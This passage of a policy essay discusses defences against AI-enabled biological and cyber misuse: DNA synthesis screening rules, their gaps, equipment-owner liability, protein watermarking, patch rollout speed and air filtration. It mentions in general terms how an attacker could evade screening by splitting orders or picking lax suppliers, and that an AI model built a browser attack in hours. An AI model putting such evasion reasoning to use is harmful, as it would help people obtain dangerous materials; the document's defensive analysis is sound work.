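Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the November policy but thinks its rules on short sequences are too weak, because someone could divide an order among suppliers that do not share records. He still hopes the policy will encourage companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out benchtop machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace these machines but does not require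 it. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without making DNA from scratch.

Holding equipment owners liable, as Buterin suggests, could fill part of this gap. A laboratory that might have to pay if an intruder used its old machine would have a reason to lock it, disconnect it from the internet or trade it in. But liability would not deter an owner who meant to use the machine for an attack.

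American screening rules could still have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, even without a treaty. That incentive is weak for a company that sells only in its own country. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

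Evidence on whether screening works is limited, partly because nobody can count the attackers who gave up. But realistic tests, in which researchers place suspicious orders with permission, can show how often companies notice them. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in such tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

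Suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and 90 percent of those recognise a dangerous one, so that 72 percent of all suppliers would stop it. An attacker who chose suppliers at random would succeed with the first one 28 percent of the time, and at least once in three attempts about 63 percent of the time. But each time a company refused an order, it would also learn that someone had tried to buy something dangerous. If companies reported refusals promptly, the police would learn of most attackers before they succeeded.

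The calculation assumes that attackers do not know which suppliers are careless. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers somewhat unsure. They also want legitimate buyers to face low costs and few delays, since a researcher who waits weeks for an ordinary order has a reason to look for a less careful supplier.

AI may also help attackers disguise what they are ordering. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a prototype from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could use the watermark to learn where a design came from. But someone with a downloaded design tool could leave it out, so an order without a watermark could still be dangerous or designed by AI.

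The policy may also be underfunded. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to do much of the work to implement it, and Drew Endy of Stanford says it is uncertain whether the agency will have enough money. Endy still regards the move from voluntary screening to checks on suppliers as real progress, 王 reports.

### Days to update software, years to protect people

A software company can sometimes write a fix in days, but users are safe only after they install it. Attackers may be ready before then, since GLM-5.3 built its fastest attack on Firefox in 12 hours. Suppose half of the users who still lack the fix install it each week. Then 82 percent are vulnerable after two days and 6 percent after four weeks. If automatic updates instead reach half of those users each day, 25 percent are vulnerable after two days and less than 1 percent after a week.

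Faster updates therefore protect people even if every attacker has a capable open model. Updating quickly is harder for a hospital, which may have to test an update before installing it on equipment that keeps patients alive. Liability for equipment owners should allow for this. A court could reasonably expect an ordinary office to install an urgent fix within days, and a hospital to isolate the equipment until it could install the fix.

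Protection against a new virus takes much longer, however much warning closed models give, because developers cannot design a vaccine until they have identified the virus. Buterin imagines a world in 2042 where instructions for a vaccine are ready within weeks, and people rely on clean indoor air, portable virus detectors and masks until then.

Air filters are useful because they work before anyone has identified the virus. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If 60 percent of infected people noticed in time, stayed home and infected nobody, the average would fall to 1.2, and the epidemic would still grow. If filters had already halved transmission, the average would be 0.6, and the epidemic would shrink. In practice, isolation would be less complete, but the filters would help even people who took no precautions.

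Installing filters in most buildings would take years at today's pace, but Buterin expects AI to speed this up. In his reply to AI 2027, he argued that if the strongest AI could cover the world in factories by 2030, the second-strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. That is a fair answer to the scenario, but it does not help much with misuse in the next few years, when people will still do most of the installation. Tom Davidson's reassurance that an AI takeover would also take years does not apply to misuse either, because a terrorist can start an epidemic without taking over the world.

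Supply checks are more valuable against biological attacks than against hacking, because someone making a virus still needs materials and a laboratory, while a hacker with a private model and an internet connection may need nothing else from a supplier. Gronvall supports DNA screening but calls it only one of many measures. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help in a natural pandemic too.
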